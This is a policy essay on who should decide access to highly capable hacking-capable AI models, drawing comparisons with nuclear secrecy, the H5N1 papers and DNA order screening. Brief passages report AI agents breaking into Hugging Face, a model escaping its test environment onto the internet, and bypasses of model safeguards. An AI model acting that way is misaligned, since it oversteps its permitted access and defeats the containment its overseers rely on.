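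A mistake in disclosing a flaw also has different consequences from a mistake in giving access to a model. Nobody can take back the details of a flaw once they are public, but the damage is limited to the software that contains it and shrinks as users install the patch. People can keep using a model to find new flaws for as long as it remains available, so the developer has to reconsider access whenever the model improves or the software changes.

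## How has access to dangerous nuclear and biological knowledge been decided?

The United States made knowledge of nuclear weapons a state secret. For research on dangerous viruses, it relied on expert advice and on its power to withhold funding. Companies that make DNA to order began vetting their customers voluntarily, and the government later made this a rule. Their vetting is the closest precedent for AI developers choosing their users.

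### Secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, defines a category called Restricted Data. It includes all information the government has not released about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone, whereas officials normally have to classify a document to make it secret. Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that under this theory the government does not have to show that anyone classified or leaked the information.

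The theory reached a court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used public sources to write an article about the hydrogen bomb for The Progressive, a political magazine, and the government sued to stop its publication. Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March. In his opinion of 28 March, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he issued a preliminary injunction to extend the ban until a full trial. He knew of no earlier American case like it, according to the encyclopedia entry *U.S. v. The Progressive*. But he reasoned that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would leave nobody able to exercise a right to publish.

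Warren's comparison assumed that an injunction could keep the information secret. The Progressive argued in *WRESTLING WITH LEVIATHAN* that more than 25 publications and broadcasts had already contained at least one of the three ideas the government wanted to protect, and that the government had sued over none of them. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government then gave up, and the appeals court dismissed the case on 1 October. Morland's article appeared in the November issue, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*. The injunction had lasted about six months, and no higher court ruled on whether the government can control an idea in this way.

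Building a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium as well as secret knowledge. These materials are expensive and hard to produce unnoticed, so governments can guard stocks and inspect factories. A leaked article about bomb design therefore leaves most readers no closer to a weapon, whereas someone who obtains a working exploit needs only a computer to use it.

AI's closest equivalent to a scarce material is the advanced chips that developers use to train the strongest models. A chip shortage limits who can build such a model much more than who can use one. Using one can be cheap, as the British tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. Secrecy also does more harm in software, because maintainers must know about a flaw to repair it.

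### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it by 2011. That year two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Their work could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but also help someone make a dangerous virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups, which submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

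The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding. *Science* said its decision would depend on whether the government created a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

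That would have been an access list for two papers, and nobody managed to create one. Freedom-of-information law could have forced the US government to release details it held, export rules complicated sending them abroad, and no one had decided who would choose the readers. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

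The board met again at the end of March and reversed itself. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The authors had clarified their results, which made the viruses look less dangerous than members had feared. For example, the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died. Members also heard more about the benefits for disease surveillance, and the government had just adopted a policy for reviewing such research at an earlier stage. Another reason was that there was no workable way to share the details selectively.

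Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. NIH had paid for the research and ran the board's office, so his complaint deserved attention, even though the new evidence could justify the reversal. A formally independent panel can still depend on an agency with a stake in its decision to set its agenda and choose its speakers.

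The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*, because European rules on dual-use goods also covered the know-how in it. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His institution then challenged the requirement, arguing that the rules exempt basic research. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015. As with the order against Anthropic's models, the main legal question remained open after the practical dispute ended.

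### Funding as the lever

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily, and they later extended it to about a year. This was possible because few laboratories did such work and their leaders knew one another.

After accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the White House paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such proposals before funding them. A broader policy, which would have given universities more responsibility for spotting risky work, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research (work that makes a pathogen more harmful in certain ways)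 and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. In June 2026, NIH was still partway through a year-long review of its own biosafety and biosecurity policies, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

Funding lets a government set conditions before a laboratory has anything to publish, but it can't constrain people who do not need the money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 percent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The share is far higher for frontier AI, because investors and customers pay for most of the work. The government can threaten to stop buying from a developer, but no grant committee approves a new model before training starts.

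### How DNA companies came to check their customers

Biologists can order DNA online from companies that make it to a given sequence and mail it to them. In 2002 scientists in New York showed that they could build poliovirus this way without starting from a live virus. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a short, harmless fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London, which revealed that many suppliers did not check their orders.

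DNA suppliers had practical reasons to screen orders before any law required it. A disaster traced to one company's DNA could ruin the whole industry, and suppliers hoped to influence any rules the government might write. They disagreed about how much screening to pay for. One German-led group wanted human experts to examine suspicious orders. In 2009, two of the largest suppliers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which they would keep updating. Critics said this was weaker than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew the plan within months.

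In November 2009 five companies, including those two, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common protocol. Epstein and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The company compares the ordered sequence with databases of regulated pathogens and other known organisms.
2. It collects the customer's address, institution and contact details, and checks the name against government lists.
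3. If the sequence resembles a dangerous one, a human expert accepts the order, asks for further checks on the customer, or refuses it.
4. For regulated pathogens, the company verifies the customer independently and asks what the DNA is for.
5. It keeps the records for eight years and can report suspicious orders to the authorities.

The consortium now has 36 members with about 80 percent of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. *Safety by design* notes that few firms specialise in making gene-length DNA. This makes screening practical, because a few dozen companies can agree on a protocol and thousands of laboratories probably could not.

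The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010, based partly on what companies were already doing. It declined to recommend an appeal process for refused customers because companies already reserve the right to turn down orders for many reasons. That argument is weaker for AI, since a refused biologist can usually try another supplier, while a defender whom Anthropic turns away may find only one or two other companies with a comparable model.

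### How well the screening works

In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered disguised pieces of DNA from 38 suppliers. A skilled laboratory could have used the pieces to reconstruct the 1918 pandemic flu virus. Thirty-six companies were willing to supply them, and twelve of these belonged to the consortium. The consortium replied that the test was misleading because the suppliers knew that the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and had screened both the orders and the customers correctly.

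The reply has some merit, because a well-known flu researcher should be able to buy flu genes. But it also implies that a respected affiliation greatly helps a customer get an order approved, and a dishonest employee of a respected laboratory has that affiliation too. The test is strong evidence that disguised orders get through when the customer looks trustworthy, but it provides little evidence about orders from strangers.

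In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft and two large DNA suppliers showed that AI protein-design tools could produce sequences that some programs for screening DNA orders missed. The team helped develop a patch, and in a second test the programs flagged 97 percent of the malicious orders. The people who found the weakness had worked from the start with the companies that could repair it.

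A buyer who knows which companies don't screen can go straight to one of them, so screening by companies with 80 percent of the market does not give 80 percent protection. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a strategy from the funder Sentinel Bio, therefore aims to make it hard for a bad actor to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Its targets for 2030 are for more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

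A calculation shows why uncertainty and reporting both matter. Suppose 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and 90 percent of those recognise a dangerous one, so 72 percent of all suppliers refuse it. A buyer keeps trying suppliers at random, and after each refusal there is a chance *r* that a report to the police ends the attempt. The buyer's overall chance of success, *s*, is the 28 percent chance of succeeding on the first try plus the chance of being refused, staying free and succeeding later: *s* = 0.28 + 0.72 × (1 − *r*) × *s*.

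| Chance that a refusal ends the attempt (*r*) | Chance that the buyer eventually succeeds (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 90% | 30% |

The percentages are illustrative, but unless suppliers report the orders they refuse, even good screening only delays a patient buyer. AI developers face the same problem when they ban an attacker who can open an account with another developer. Reporting won't help if the buyer can identify suppliers that don't screen, because there will be no refusal to report.

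### From custom to condition

Companies that screen carefully bear costs that careless competitors avoid, and expert review has become a larger share of the total cost while DNA has become cheaper. This helps explain why large American suppliers have supported a law covering the whole US market. They would also benefit from one, since big companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that such rules could entrench the incumbents. Anthropic has similarly mixed motives for seeking binding rules on every leading AI developer.

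In 2024, the Biden administration decided that federally funded researchers should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but it let suppliers attest to their own screening. Executive Order 14292 scrapped that framework in May 2025 and called for a replacement within 90 days. In the meantime, researchers were unsure which guidance applied. The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

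Under the policy, the standards institute NIST sets the screening standards, maintains the list of dangerous sequences and tests the screening programs. The health department publishes a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with an approved program and report flagged orders to the authorities. Researchers who buy from suppliers not on the list can lose their federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

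According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do its part in time. Kevin Esvelt, one of the researchers behind the 2024 test, welcomed the policy but thought its length threshold was too easy to get around. The policy does not bind privately funded buyers, and a later administration could revise it without Congress.

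Rules elsewhere vary a good deal:

| Where | What the rule requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US, federally funded research | Buy only from approved suppliers | Phased in, full force in October 2027 |
| US, whole market | All sellers would have to screen | Bills in both chambers of Congress |
| European Union | All sellers would have to screen, with fines of up to 5% of yearly worldwide revenue | Proposed, adoption expected in 2027 |
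| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance for sellers and users | In place since October 2024 |
| New Zealand | All sellers would have to screen | Bill stalled over its other provisions |
| China | No national screening policy | Some large suppliers screen under the consortium's protocol |

The Senate bill dates from January. The House received its own bill on 31 August and sent it to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). An international technical standard for screening has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it, as *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out. US rules can still have effects abroad because US buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of synthetic DNA purchases. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a screening requirement for everyone who sells to US buyers could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

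### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI developers most resemble DNA suppliers when only a few companies offer a dangerous capability as a service. Both can check customers before supplying them, and OpenAI's identity checks for security researchers serve much the same purpose as a DNA company's. The developer of a hosted model can also monitor how customers use it, whereas a DNA company usually can't track its product after shipping it.

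Requests are harder for an AI developer to judge than for a DNA company. A DNA company can compare an order with the genomes of known pathogens, and an expert can take a day to examine a doubtful match. No comparable list exists for software flaws that nobody has found yet, and a defender's request for an exploit may be identical to an attacker's. The AI developer therefore has to rely more on who the customer is. The consortium sells DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories and research institutions. If AI developers copied that rule, many volunteer maintainers of open-source software would not qualify.

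Outside testing of the kind used on DNA suppliers would also work well for AI developers. With a developer's permission, researchers could send made-up applicants through its identity checks and count how many gained access. The DNA industry had screened orders for about two decades before the government assigned a public body to test suppliers this way.

The comparison is also weakest on the number of suppliers. Laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that print DNA without a supplier, much as anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer. The new American policy requires these machines to refuse any job that an approved screening program has not cleared, except for limited offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new machines, although many older ones are in use. But open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro differ from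 these machines because anyone can download another copy.

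## Who is better placed to decide well, developers or public bodies?

DNA companies choose their own customers, and under the new American policy a public body will test how well they screen orders. Whether AI developers should have similar freedom depends partly on who has the right to decide, and partly on what developers and agencies know, how quickly they can act and what they stand to gain. Developers know far more about their own models than agencies do, but agencies can see threats that no single company can. However, the American agencies best suited to checking developers were short of money, staff and direction in 2026.

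### What each side knows

A developer's staff can run a model without its safeguards, see which requests the classifiers block and examine suspicious accounts. Outsiders learn much of this late or never. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that wants more money for government testing, writes that competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about frontier models secret. It adds that officials get few briefings, most of them general and sanitised. TechSpot, citing an analysis in The Conversation, reports that governments lack the data, infrastructure and expertise to evaluate these models on their own.

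But a developer sees only its own customers. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile group is preparing an attack, or that the group uses several companies' models. Agencies can also test a model on systems that no company is allowed to see. In June, Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, a US official told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood a controlled test of internal networks. Even if the official is right, Anthropic could not have run that test by itself.

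Public testers sometimes find problems that developers miss. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI, the British institute, and none found by CAISI, its American counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This is good evidence that AISI adds to the developers' own testing, but weaker evidence that CAISI doesn't, because the companies may have left some of CAISI's findings out of their reports.

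### What the agencies can afford

The two testing bodies differ greatly in size, and CISA, the American agency for civilian cyber defence, has been shrinking:

| Agency | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million for 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's |
| AISI | Almost six times CAISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| CISA | Trump proposed cutting up to $707 million | Down by about a third since early 2025 |

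CAISI's $15 million budget consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about 43 people and no computing. IFP thinks the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. FedScoop (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". The White House asked for $27 million for 2027, but Transformer reports that a procedural rule limited a House bill to $20 million.

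Leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in a letter to the commerce secretary. In September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the centre's new name, listed six teams, none of them hiring, and described the centre as reporting to NIST's director. By November its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News, and it still had no permanent leader.

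More money alone would not give CAISI influence. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the June export-control order took them offline. Its results apparently had little effect on the order, which Transformer attributes to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. A government can therefore have the right experts and still decide without them. Outsiders also cannot tell how much those experts know, because officials stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it resume, arguing that published findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

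CISA has different knowledge, and security teams at banks, power companies and water utilities have often relied on it to tell them about threats and what to fix first. But Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency's chief AI officer left in 2025 and nobody replaced her, and quotes an industry source who described the agency as "at the table, not in the game" in the response to Mythos. CISA still had no permanent director in May, though it planned to hire more than 300 people. Some experts had doubted its effectiveness even before the cuts.

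### How American agencies got Mythos, and lost it

In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations, including the NSA, access to Claude Mythos Preview. Large technology companies were using the model, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Axios reported that CISA, the agency responsible for helping hospitals and utilities defend themselves, did not have access, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. It was unclear whether turmoil inside CISA had contributed to the delay.

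CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* reported that the White House's cyber office had not yet set clear rules for how the agency should use it. Technology leaders at other agencies also lacked directions for obtaining the model and using it on their networks (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026). Officials discussed having CISA coordinate scans for the whole federal government (Washington Technology, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, 2026).

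CISA started using the model fairly soon. By early July it was searching the government's code for flaws that spies or criminals could exploit, according to a Reuters report cited in *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026). CPO Magazine reported that anonymous sources said the team had found a "large number" of vulnerabilities but gave no count. If CISA had been ready and on the list in April, it could have started this work about two months earlier.

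The June order was meant to keep foreigners away from the models it covered, but it also interrupted some of the US government's own security work. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. A US official said the agency's red teams, which attack its own systems to find weaknesses, had been authorised to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing. The agency may still have been able to use earlier versions under other arrangements. CISA could keep using the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

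The American order also locked Britain's AISI out of Anthropic's models while it was evaluating them, according to TechSpot. AISI knew more about the models' safeguards than most American agencies did. The United States gave no warning to Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance.

### Speed and the cost of haste

Developers can grant access to an existing model quickly. Anthropic aims to answer individual applicants to its verification programme within two days, while the government's voluntary review can take up to 30 days and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. This comparison overstates the developers' advantage in speed, because admitting one researcher is a much smaller decision than releasing a new model. Before Anthropic published criteria, organisations spent two months lobbying it for access.

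A developer can also refuse a customer immediately, or close one account and leave the others open. Developers do not publish how long they take to notice and stop misuse, so how fast they act in practice is unknown.

The government has shown that it can force a model offline within hours, but restoring access after the June order took weeks.

Officials sometimes have to act before they know how serious a problem is. Suppose a newly reported bypass has probability *p* of being serious, and a serious bypass does harm *H* each day the model stays online. A shutdown prevents that harm but causes losses *L* each day, including the work that defenders lose. Shutting the model down is worthwhile if *p* × *H* > *L*, or *p* > *L*/*H*. If the possible harm is 20 times the losses, a shutdown is justified when the chance that the bypass is serious is above 5 percent. If officials can halve the losses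 by letting vetted defenders and government testers keep their access, that threshold falls to 2.5 percent.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure *H* precisely, but the calculation shows that weak evidence can justify quick action if the action is narrow. Officials also have to keep checking *p*, because once tests push it below the threshold, each further day of the shutdown does more harm than good. The June order was broad, and it stopped work by some of the people best able to estimate *p*. Anthropic knew most about what the bypass could produce, while intelligence agencies might have known whether anyone hostile was using it, so neither could make a good estimate alone.

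Developers make hasty decisions too. Longer testing before release might have found the weakness in Fable 5 that Amazon reported two days after launch. But the government reportedly knew about the launch in advance, and that notice did not help much without enough testing.

### What developers stand to gain

Developers earn money by giving people access. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks before the June order. A company planning to sell shares has a strong reason to keep its newest product available, and the government says Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5. But Anthropic's tests of weaker models also gave it a technical reason to refuse, and no public evidence shows that the planned share sale influenced its choice.

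Holding a model back can also benefit its developer. Calling a model too dangerous for general release advertises how capable it is, and early access is a valuable favour to a business partner. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was among Glasswing's first partners, but its cloud service runs systems for many other organisations, which would have been a good reason to include it anyway. A critic would need to show favouritism by finding less important partners that were admitted ahead of more important applicants, and Anthropic has not published the applications.

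Competition gives even a cautious developer a reason to release. If one company waits while another sells a similar model, the first loses customers and the public gains only a little time. A government can reduce this pressure by setting the same rule for every company within its reach, which does not include Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. Despite this pressure, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview when no law required it to, and in November it paused general release of new frontier models.

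### What governments stand to gain

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who writes Hyperdimensional, argues that companies will use models like Mythos "almost entirely for cyberdefense", whereas governments sometimes keep vulnerabilities secret to use them for spying or attacks. The NSA did this for years with the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. An agency that helps choose who gets a model may therefore be slow to approve people who would fix the flaws it uses.

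One of Ball's readers replied that a public body can be independent of the president and the police, and suggested AISI as an example. AISI is part of the British government, so it is not fully independent, but it does not run hacking operations. Ball's argument is therefore a strong reason to keep spy agencies from controlling access lists, but a weaker reason to deny all public bodies a say. The NSA also has defensive staff who need flaws fixed, and its December warning about weaknesses in encryption is limited evidence of restraint.

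Governments can also use access decisions to reward or punish companies. In February the Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers it considers unsafe to rely on, during a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. By April the NSA, part of the same department, was using Mythos. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary to discuss using Mythos elsewhere in government, Axios reported. After the June order, Axios observed, the government had listed Anthropic as too dangerous for its own use and, on a separate list, as too dangerous for foreigners.

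A military can reasonably avoid a supplier whose terms might stop it from using a product when needed. But the NSA's use of Mythos makes it harder to argue that Anthropic's technology was itself a danger. Whether the Pentagon wanted reliable suppliers or to punish Anthropic is still disputed, and the June order raises a separate question about the Commerce Department's motives.

Large companies may also gain from their access to the president. In October, Trump met the heads of the country's largest AI companies and then announced a new "Super Intelligence Force" led by four officials (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), but it can still influence officials who do have legal powers. The meeting alone does not show that the companies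 got favourable treatment.

The table separates what officials did from the motives that people might infer:

| Known conduct | Possible motive | Evidence about the motive |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk | Punishing it for limiting military use | A judge found the Pentagon's measures unlawful, but a divided appeals panel upheld its exclusion of Claude |
| The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Continuing the Pentagon's quarrel | The defence secretary celebrated the order, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, denied a connection |
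| The White House removed Burns from CAISI | Distrust of a former Anthropic employee | Transformer and Khanna both report this belief, and Khanna asked the department to explain the removal |
| The NSA used Mythos | Collecting flaws for attacks | The agency has kept flaws before, but no public case involves Mythos |

Although none of these inferences is certain, the Pentagon dispute gives other developers reason to worry. They cannot tell whether a disagreement over a military contract will affect how officials treat their next model.

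### The developer's own use

Limits on customer access do not apply to the developer, whose staff and AI agents use a model before anyone else. For example, a stricter customer access list would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out.

The developer is usually the first to know about accidents of this kind, and has commercial reasons to keep quiet about them. An outside body could require the developer to report them, and could check how it isolates its tests. That body would need secure systems of its own, because testing a model can be dangerous whoever does it. Khanna's letter cites a researcher's report that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment onto the open internet in August while a third party was testing it.

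### Which decisions suit which side

Developers are better equipped to build safeguards, check individual requests and close accounts, because this work requires constant access to the model and to records of its use. A mistake about one account usually affects one customer, and the developer can correct it quickly. A government office that had to approve each request would be far too slow, even with AISI's budget.

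Public bodies are better placed to check a developer's claims about its safeguards because they do not profit from the release. AISI has shown that a well-staffed public tester can do this. CAISI may have the skills, but in 2026 it lacked money, stable leadership and influence. Agencies should also be better at warning several companies about the same attacker, though that judgement is based more on the intelligence they collect than on published examples.

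Deciding whether to release a model, or to withdraw it in an emergency, requires knowledge from the developer, which can show what the model does, and from a public agency, which may know who is likely to misuse it. The dispute in June gives no reason to leave an emergency decision entirely to either one.

The evidence is too thin to say whether developers or public bodies would be better at choosing who gets to use a restricted model. Anthropic's first list of Mythos users left out CISA and most volunteer maintainers. The White House then opposed a longer list, partly to protect the government's own use of the model. Nobody has compared how many flaws get repaired under lists chosen by developers and by officials. The evidence also doesn't show which side handles newly found flaws better. Anthropic publishes how many flaws it reports and how many of them maintainers patch, but the government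 has not said how many CISA and the NSA have found with Mythos, or how many of those they have passed on.

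## Who has the right to decide, and who is left out?

Being good at making a decision does not give anyone the right to make it. Suppose Anthropic had chosen the best possible first users for Mythos. A Kenyan bank that it turned down could still ask why an American company had the authority to decide whether the bank could use the model to defend itself. The bank could ask the same question if the US government had made the choice.

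### The argument from legitimacy

A decision-maker is legitimate if it has the right to decide, so that people have reason to accept the result even when they dislike it. The argument against leaving access to a developer alone has five steps:

1. A decision to release, withhold or withdraw a model that can attack shared infrastructure changes how safe almost every internet user is.
2. Users cannot escape the effect by choosing another product.
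3. Anyone who makes such a decision for other people should answer to them, which means giving them some way to influence it, question it and get mistakes corrected.
4. A company's managers answer mainly to its owners and customers, and most of the people affected are neither.
5. A company should therefore not have the final say on its own.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar complaint in July, when he called AI an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

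The first two steps hold up well for flaws in routing or in a library as widely used as Log4j. The third is more open to dispute. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that being affected by a choice does not by itself give anyone a right to a say in it. If four men propose to the same woman, her answer greatly affects all of them, but they do not get to vote on it.

Nozick's example of a woman who refuses a suitor fits decisions about who gets a restricted model better than decisions about release. The woman withholds something the suitor had no right to, and a developer that denies a bank access could say the same. A developer that releases a model strangers can use to attack the bank endangers it, and people who endanger others have stronger obligations, in both law and ordinary morality, than people who decline to help. But a developer that has hastened the danger also owes people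 more help than a bystander would. The case for giving affected people a say is therefore strongest for decisions about release, and weaker, though still substantial, for decisions about who gets a restricted model.

### May a company choose its own customers?

Businesses can normally choose their customers without giving a reason. In *Claude Mythos*, Crespo praises Anthropic for holding its model back and compares this restraint with aviation and nuclear power, where safety checks come before wide use. But in those industries, a regulator outside the company approves the aircraft or the reactor. Crespo also wants independent validation of AI models to be mandatory, so the comparison supports an outside check more than it supports leaving the decision to Anthropic.

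The freedom to choose customers has long had exceptions. English courts made innkeepers and ferrymen serve all travellers on reasonable terms, and legislators later put similar duties on railways and telephone companies. The public depended on these businesses and had few alternatives. Mythos Preview came close to that position in April, when no other model could write exploits nearly as well. The case for such a duty weakened as rivals caught up, but the argument about exposure still holds because each new supplier is another possible source of attacks.

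A sensible rule would require the developer of a dangerous model to judge every applicant by the same published test, but not to serve everyone.

Congress's inaction does not amount to consent for developers to control access. Developers can argue that they already answer to the public through the law, because legislators could restrict them and have chosen not to. That would be a good argument if Congress had considered the matter and decided to trust developers, but Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described Congress in June as "frozen on AI" ahead of the midterm elections. With Congress deadlocked, somebody else had to act in the meantime. Anthropic could not avoid the decision in April, since giving Mythos Preview to everyone or to nobody would also have been a choice. Its authority was reasonable as a stopgap, but that does not entitle it to keep the role.

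### Whose government?

If the US government made the decision, American voters could remove the officials responsible. But only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States, and the rest depend on the same protocols and libraries. The export-control order of June 2026 even treated all foreigners as the risk. Canadians could not vote against those officials or expect them to weigh a Canadian hospital's interests equally with an American hospital's.

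A government can be held to account in ways that a company can't. After the June order, members of Congress questioned the official in charge of export controls, and an American customer sued. But the order ended before a court could rule on it, and the government never published the evaluation it said it had relied on. Axios called the administration's approach a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies, with few published standards. Voters cannot judge a decision well if they do not know what rule it followed, so an unexplained order from an elected government may in practice be no more accountable than a company's choice.

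### What accountability requires

Anyone who decides on access should publish the criteria, give reasons, allow appeals and accept independent review. These steps protect, among others, defenders who need the model and users who might suffer if an attacker gets it.

When a programme publishes its criteria, applicants know what they must do to qualify, and outsiders can check whether similar applicants get similar answers. Attackers can read the criteria too, which is a good reason to keep some tests secret, such as the exact questions that measure a model's hacking skill, but a weaker reason to hide the rules for choosing users. Even if attackers know that a programme checks identity documents and employment, they still have to fake them.

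Officials have to give reasons specific to the case. A company cannot work out what to fix from the phrase "national security threat", which Anthropic says it heard from officials on 12 June. If the evidence comes from spying, officials can give the company an outline and show the full evidence to a reviewer with a security clearance.

An appeal is useful only if someone other than the original decision-maker can change the result in time to matter. AISI estimates that open-weight models are only 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, so an appeal that takes six months could easily outlast the advantage the applicant was asking for. In an emergency, officials may have to act first and hear the appeal afterwards.

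Independent review covers cases that appeals miss. A volunteer maintainer who never heard of a programme cannot appeal against being left out of it. A reviewer who can see the whole list might notice that it contains plenty of banks and almost no maintainers of the libraries that those banks use. The reviewer should neither sell the model nor use it for spying. The American arrangements of 2026 mostly fell short of these standards:

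| Arrangement | Published criteria | How to challenge a decision | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April | None that applicants could use | Lobby Anthropic | None announced |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, October | Yes | Reapply to Anthropic after seven days | None announced |
| Export-control order, June | None | Negotiate or sue | A court, but the order ended first |
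| Voluntary US review | Threshold classified, framework unpublished | The executive order creates no right to sue | None announced |

Anthropic's programme in October did better on criteria than either government arrangement. It still lets the company judge complaints about its own decisions.

### Too much power in a few hands

A developer with a scarce model can choose which companies and countries get to defend themselves first. All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners were American. Their products run worldwide, so many foreigners benefited, but the list also shows whose systems an American company thinks of first. A citizen of another country might name her own government's cyber agency as a trustworthy defender.

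Choosing among governments is harder still. Two hostile neighbours might both ask for a model, or an elected government might ask while jailing its opponents. In the second case, the developer would have to decide whether to help protect the government's networks, knowing that the government might use the model against dissidents. Diplomats also make such decisions, often badly, but citizens can at least hold their government responsible for them.

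A state with such a model poses different dangers from a developer. Breaking into many systems has traditionally required a large skilled staff, any of whom might refuse an improper order or report it. If AI agents do most of the work, a few loyal officials may be enough. A state can also arrest its critics and compel companies to help, which no developer can do. American agencies face little outside oversight in this area. The board that decides which flaws to keep secret consists entirely of executive-branch officials, and agencies can withhold some sensitive cases from most of its members.

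allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports UN Secretary-General António Guterres's concern that power is moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", and that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies.

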